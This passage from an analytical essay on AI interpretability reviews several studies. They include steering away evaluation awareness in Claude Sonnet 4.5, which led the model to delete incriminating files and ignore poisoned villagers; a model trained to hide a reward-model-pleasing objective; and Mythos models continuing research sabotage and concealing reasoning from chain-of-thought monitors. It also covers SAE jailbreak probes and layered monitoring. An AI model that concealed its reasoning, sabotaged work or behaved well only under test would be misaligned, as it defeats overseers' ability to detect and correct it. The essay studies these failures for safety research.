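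Patel's own argument suggests that interpretability could benefit less from AI than other AI research does. He notes that mathematicians want to understand new ideas, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a method makes training more efficient or models smarter. AI is very good at solving well-defined problems, so it should help the companies even more than it helps mathematics. Ambitious interpretability is more like mathematics, because its goal is understanding.

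How much AI speeds up a field depends heavily on the share of the work it can do. If AI makes 90% of capabilities research ten times as fast and leaves the other 10% unchanged, the field as a whole becomes 1 / (0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3 times as fast. If AI does the same for only 60% of interpretability, that field becomes 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2 times as fast. Interpretability would then fall further behind despite speeding up. These shares are invented, but they show why it matters which parts of interpretability a computer can check.

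| Part of the work | How a computer can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a neuron | Predict its activations from the description | Rare uses and weak activations |
| Finding a circuit | Switch off the circuit, then everything else | Behavior outside the test inputs |
| Estimating a failure rate | Compare the estimate with sampling | Failures too rare to sample |
| Finding a hidden behavior | Plant one in a model and see whether the method finds it | Problems unlike those people plant |
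| Deciding what counts as an explanation | No agreed check | Whether the field is answering the right question |

A computer can check much of the daily work in interpretability. An AI agent could propose a circuit, test it, learn why it failed and try again thousands of times. This is probably why the neuron research moved so quickly in the autumn of 2026. AlgZoo suits automation well for the same reason, since its networks take little compute to run and a computer can check how close an estimate of their accuracy is. If an AI could explain the 432-parameter network, that would show that progress no longer depended on how many experts had a few months free.

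The checks become less reliable when an AI optimizes for them. An agent scored on predicting activations can write a long list of examples instead of finding the rule behind them. An agent looking for small circuits can choose tasks that have them. In mathematics, a computer can verify a formal proof step by step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Interpretability has no equivalent yet. ARC's plan to write explanations in a formal language is partly an attempt to create one. But an algorithm must also be able to estimate behavior from the explanation, and so far that works only for very small trained networks.

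Someone also has to decide what AI should explain. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities. His reply is encouraging for interpretability if its remaining problems are already well defined, as Gao's stricter tests and ARC's estimates are meant to be. It's less encouraging if the field still lacks the right concepts, and it may have lacked them for several years if Cammarata is right about superposition.

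Companies and governments can change the comparison by deciding what AI labor is used for. Christiano wants developers to stop improving frontier AI algorithms until security and alignment are ready, and to concentrate on those in the meantime. During such a pause, *c* would fall while *i* could stay high. At ten times today's pace, ten years of interpretability research would take one year. Without a pause, a company could still give interpretability a larger share of its AI labor, but its progress on the models it sells would slow.

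Erdil's forecast leaves more time for ambitious work even if nobody pauses. If AI takes until about 2040 to automate everything and there is no intelligence explosion before then, researchers could have more than a decade of steadily improving AI assistants, and time to learn when they are wrong. On Kokotajlo's forecast, most of the help from AI would arrive in the same year or two as the danger. Ambitious researchers who take his forecast seriously have a reason to spend 2027 preparing problems and tests that an AI could start on immediately, since there may be little time to devise them later.

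## Whether tools built on partial understanding keep working

If full understanding probably won't arrive by 2030, developers who face dangerous systems before then will have to rely on partial understanding. The pragmatic case therefore depends on today's tools helping with real safety problems and continuing to work until those systems arrive. There is good evidence that some of these tools help, although the best-known success is less clear-cut than its admirers suggest. Much less is known about how long the tools will keep working.

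### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 "honeypot" scenarios that tempt a model to do something unethical. In one, the model has been leaking its employer's techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to expose the leak, but a maintenance window would let the model delete the files without leaving a record. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that it seemed to be in a test.

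To find out whether it would behave as well without that suspicion, researchers made steering vectors. The simplest kind needed only two sentences. One described the assistant as an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the other described it as an AI having a conversation with a user. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of each sentence and subtracted one from the other:

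*v* = *a*(testing) − *a*(conversation)

Most of what the sentences have in common cancels out, which leaves a direction *v* associated with testing. While the model worked through a scenario, the researchers subtracted a multiple of *v* from its activations at every token. A small multiple had no effect and a large one made the model incoherent, so they tuned the multiple by trial and error.

They tried 14 vectors, four from pairs of prompts and ten from SAE features. They had found four of these features by comparing an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one. One of the four, a feature for fake or suspicious content, had become much more active on the honeypot scenarios during training, even before the model began to answer.

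All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, in up to 8–9% of the scenarios, while most of the others produced rates of 1–5% or zero. In the compliance scenario, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should. The unsteered model refused to delete them and didn't mention a test, so it may have recognized one without saying so.

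The researchers also steered the model in longer audits, where another AI played out the scenario. In one, the model ran a mine whose runoff was poisoning nearby villages. Without steering, it refused to take part because it recognized the scenario as a test. When the researchers suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, it kept maximizing production after learning about the poisoned villagers.

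### Whether steering revealed the behavior or caused it

To check whether any strong steering would make the model misbehave, Anthropic steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength as the others. None of them led to a misaligned action in the honeypot scenarios.

That check can't rule out a vector that mixes evaluation awareness with ethics. Subtracting such a vector would weaken the model's ethics along with its suspicion of a test, so a model that always behaves well in real use might misbehave when steered. Anthropic says it can't definitively exclude this possibility but thinks it is unlikely, because its prompt pairs don't refer to good or bad behavior and the texts that activate the SAE features don't seem to be about ethics. The steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning.

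Researchers can test steering better when they already know how the model behaves outside evaluations. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently when they are being evaluated. If steering works, it should make these models behave during an evaluation as they were trained to behave outside one.

Anthropic also found signs of silent test awareness without interpreting any activations. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The researchers took Sonnet 4.5's scores and exaggerated how they differed from Sonnet 4's:

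amplified score = new score + *α* × (new score − old score)

With *α* = 1, the change from the old model to the new one is applied twice. The amplified model described scenarios as tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, including one where Sonnet 4.5 had shown no suspicion. This suggests that suspicion was already affecting Sonnet 4.5's scores, but doesn't show how the model would have behaved without it.

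*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concludes that Anthropic's tests were measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment. The system card's results are more mixed. On 50 scenarios about research sabotage, steering raised the rate of misbehavior from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero whichever vector the researchers used. Steering also had a larger effect on an early version of Sonnet 4.5 than on the final one, so training had probably improved the model's behavior as well as its ability to spot tests. Even the 8–9% misbehavior rate is lower than Sonnet 4's, and luck may have raised it a little because it's the highest of 14 results.

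Anthropic concluded that the model's good behavior depended partly on recognizing tests. That finding was useful because anyone who relied on the unsteered tests would have been too confident. But 8% isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. The scenarios are artificial, and the features Anthropic identified explained only a small part of why the model behaved well on one attempt and badly on another.

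Steering didn't fix the tests for later models either. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage from the system card that Simon Willison quotes. That was because the model had often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected it to be just as aware when it didn't say so.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Nobody could grade the audit of Sonnet 4.5, because nobody knew how the model really behaved outside tests. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise that had a known answer. Researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One invented flaw was that reward models favor any recipe that contains chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of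 the flaws. It also exploited the other five, so it had learned the general objective of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it never to admit to this objective.

Four teams who knew nothing about the training investigated the model, and three of them found the objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It prompted the model with a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors, then looked through the active SAE features until one led to the documents about reward models.

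Anthropic was astonished at first, but later found that an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, worked just as well with the same sentence. Sam Marks, who worked on the exercise, took this mainly as evidence that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than researchers had realized.

The SAE was more useful when the auditor knew less. Suppose an auditor knows only that the model put chocolate in an omelette. A search for similar documents returns more recipes, which don't explain the chocolate. But SAE features for the reward models' flaws are active while the model writes the recipe, and by switching these features on and off, the researchers could show that they were responsible for the chocolate.

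Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from one exercise with four teams. If a model develops a bad objective by accident, there may be no small set of training documents that explains it. AI agents later uncovered a problem without the training data, which is better evidence that internal tools help, but people had planted that problem too.

### What sparse autoencoders turned out to be good for

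Google DeepMind's team lost confidence in SAEs after testing them against simpler tools. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to a Gemma 2 model with nine billion parameters. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safety training). They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks.

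An ordinary probe coped better with the new prompts than a probe that used only a few SAE features. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the SAE probe would have fewer chances to pick up accidental cues. Each score in the table is the chance that a classifier rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

| Classifier | Familiar kinds of prompts | New kinds of prompts |
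|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 1.0 | Over 0.999 |
| Probe on one SAE feature | Couldn't fit the training prompts | Worse than the ordinary probe |
| Probe on about 20 SAE features | Close to the ordinary probe | Distinctly worse |
| Ordinary probe on activations rebuilt by the SAE | About 0.002 lower | About 0.05 lower |

The last row helps explain the result. The part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct mattered more than 25 times as much on new prompts as on familiar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap between SAE probes and ordinary probes.

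SAEs did help Smith and colleagues clean their data. One of the best features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones was active on question marks, and it separated them well because all the questions were in the harmless set. They fixed this before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the ordinary probe's excellent score. They think they could plausibly have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

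The experiment counts against SAEs but supports pragmatic interpretability in general. An ordinary probe, which takes fewer resources than most internal tools, was almost perfect on jailbreaks that were not in its training data. Smith and colleagues expect that developers could already use such probes to monitor leading models for many kinds of unsafe behavior.

The results were worse for ambitious interpretability. Smith and colleagues concluded that current SAEs are far from providing the complete list of features that Olah had hoped for, and doubted that a single correct list exists. Marks disagreed that the probe experiment tests this hope, since even a perfect SAE might not produce a better classifier if "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few concepts. But Marks accepted that people who were counting on a complete and accurate account of a model probably had "a big update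 to make".

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, using artificial data whose true features were known in advance. SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. A real model's features may be easier or harder to recover, but a method that misses nine in ten is a poor basis for a complete list of them. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* also reports disappointing results, but still considers it reasonable to pursue a more ambitious version of SAEs if someone has a promising idea. The autumn's findings about readable neurons give ambitious researchers another way forward, without SAEs.

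In the two-case model, the SAE results lower the chance of success for any work that depends on SAEs, whether ambitious or pragmatic. They provide little evidence about other methods of either kind.

Marks thinks people have been testing interpretability on the wrong problems, and that it should be most valuable where nobody can collect data that separates a good mechanism from a bad one. For example, a model might give the answer it believes or the answer it expects people to believe, and the two look the same as long as people are right. In an earlier experiment, Marks and colleagues used SAE features to stop a classifier of biographies from relying on gender, without any examples labeled by gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the experiment shows that the approach is possible but not that it was needed. Another participant in the discussion doubted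 that such problems will arise often if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

### How similar an early AGI would be

Nanda and colleagues expect AGI to come soon and resemble today's models. If it does, methods that work now have a good chance of working when they matter most. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they add that trying hard to understand the newest models is a fairly robust plan even if designs change, because researchers can adapt. A later AGI would leave more time for designs to change.

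It is plausible that early AGI will share its basic design with today's models, since a company that wants AGI within three years has little time to replace that design. But a tool can fail even if the design stays the same. Anthropic's tests became less informative because Sonnet 4.5 was better than earlier models at recognizing them. An early AGI could have the same architecture as today's models and be much better at recognizing tests.

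A steering vector is specific to one model, since the same direction generally means something else in a model with different weights. For a new model, researchers can hope to reuse the method for finding the vector, but not the vector itself. Nanda and colleagues similarly value research on current models mostly for what it shows about methods.

Simple tools are easier to remake for a new model. Researchers can make a new vector for evaluation awareness with little more than a pair of sentences and access to the model. An SAE has to be trained at considerable expense, and then researchers have to work out what its features mean. They can sometimes reuse an SAE on close relatives of the original model. Anthropic trained one on a version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through the later stages of training, and found that it reconstructed the activations of other versions about as well as those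 of the version it was trained on. Those versions were all stages of one model, so the result is only weak evidence that an SAE would work on the next generation.

Suppose that each year there is a 15% chance that some change in AI makes a recipe stop working. The recipe would then have a 61% chance of still working after three years, but only a 9% chance after fifteen. The 15% is invented, but under any constant yearly risk, a recipe is less likely to still work after a longer wait. This is why pragmatic work had a lower chance of helping in the two-case model if AGI is late. Researchers can repair recipes as they fail, and a longer wait gives them more time to do it. But they would still have to notice the failure, which is hard when nobody knows what the right reading should be.

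### Evidence from newer models

Anthropic has published readings for several recent models, using the same general method for each. An investigator with interpretability tools examines a transcript, and a judge then scores how strongly the model's internal state connects to what it did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The Mythos 5.2 figure matters to the general public too, because the widely available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

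So the method still produces readings on models much more capable than Sonnet 4.5, but nobody knows the true rates of awareness, and the rise could reflect more awareness, better detection or both. To show that a method keeps its accuracy, researchers would have to plant the same behavior in successive generations of models and compare how often the method finds it.

cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does. Awareness alone isn't necessarily a problem, because a model could recognize every test and behave the same way in real use. For Sonnet 4.5, steering gave at least a rough idea of the difference. A reader of the 43% figure can't tell whether the model's choices would have been worse if it had believed the situation was real.

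The Jacobian lens is one of Anthropic's newer tools for reading activations. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Researchers average the Jacobians from many positions in many texts to get one fixed linear map for each layer, which translates that layer's activations into words. For example, if a model has to name the capital of the state that contains a certain city, a good lens could show the state's name in a middle layer, even though the model writes only the capital.

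The average includes some very noisy positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, that sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights. The weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, the new lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

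These preliminary results compare lenses, not generations of models. Still, the method should be easy to repeat, because researchers compute the lens from the model itself and don't need examples of deception or any other concept. A greater risk is that the lens will miss things, because it relies on a linear map and on words, and a later model could reason in ways that neither captures well.

Anthropic also trusted steering enough to plan to use it in a product with a newer model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of those models' system card, reports that Anthropic intended to steer the model in a narrow set of cases, without telling the user, so that it wouldn't help develop frontier AI. After a strong public reaction, Anthropic changed its approach within 48 hours, and affected requests now go visibly to Claude Opus 4.8. The plan doesn't show how well the steering worked.

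### As written reasoning becomes less informative

Reading the chain of thought was enough to explain why Gemini resisted shutdown, and it takes almost no effort. Recent Anthropic models give reasons to doubt that it will stay so useful. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports a test in which Claude Mythos Preview, an early model in the Mythos line, started partway through a task, after some small steps to compromise research. The model continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its actions were also much more likely to conflict with its written reasoning than when the other two did. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would therefore be least reliable when the model is sabotaging research.

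*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that during training, the model sometimes considered internally how a grader would score its work but wrote none of this down, and that at least one case involved deliberate concealment.

Part of the problem may come from an avoidable mistake. In roughly 8% of cases in one stage of training, the program that calculated rewards had access to the model's written reasoning. Training against a signal that people use for monitoring can make it less reliable, though Anthropic is unsure how much this accident mattered. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such accidents can hide misbehavior or make it look unintentional. If developers use the affected models to begin training later ones, those could inherit some of the problem.

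A company can prevent accidents of this kind by being more careful. Lindsey emphasizes a cause that would be more difficult to address: newer models can solve harder problems without writing anything down. This is a by-product of greater capability, and companies have strong reasons to keep making models more capable.

When a model's written reasoning is less informative, internal tools become more necessary, as Anthropic's new priorities reflect, but also harder to check. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, researchers found some of the SAE features by looking at moments when the model had written that it was in a test. They then confirmed that their vectors worked, in part by counting how much less often the model wrote this. If the model had never put its suspicions into words, they would have lost both sources of evidence and had to depend more on pairs of prompts and on models with planted behavior.

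### What partial tools can't promise

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable. The argument was that a deceptive AI can write whatever people want to read but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. By 2025 he had concluded that this argument applies a lower standard to interpretability than to other methods. Interpretability tools also miss things, and researchers have no independent record of a model's thoughts to check the tools' results against. Models have some clean structure but also seem to contain many messy special rules. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he isn't sure.

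Ruling out deception in a model is much harder than finding an example of it. Nanda asks whether understanding 90% of the model would be enough, or 99%, or 99.99%. This problem applies equally to ambitious interpretability, which can rule out deception only when its account of the model is very nearly complete.

He recommends several layers of imperfect protection instead. If two monitors each miss 30% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, together they miss 9%. Six such monitors would miss less than 0.1%, which is about the standard Nanda has in mind when he calls a safeguard highly reliable. But if all six miss the same actions, together they still miss 30%. An internal probe is therefore worth adding even when it's less accurate than a monitor that reads the chain of thought, as long as it tends to fail in different cases.

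Nanda doubts that any of this will be reliable enough for superintelligence without a breakthrough. He is more hopeful about the first AI systems able to transform the world, which should be easier to evaluate and control. If people can safely use those systems to find better methods, today's methods need to work only until those are found. He makes no prediction about what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. In 2025 he thought monitoring the chain of thought was probably a better first choice than interpretability for the early systems. The results from Mythos Preview make that ranking less certain.
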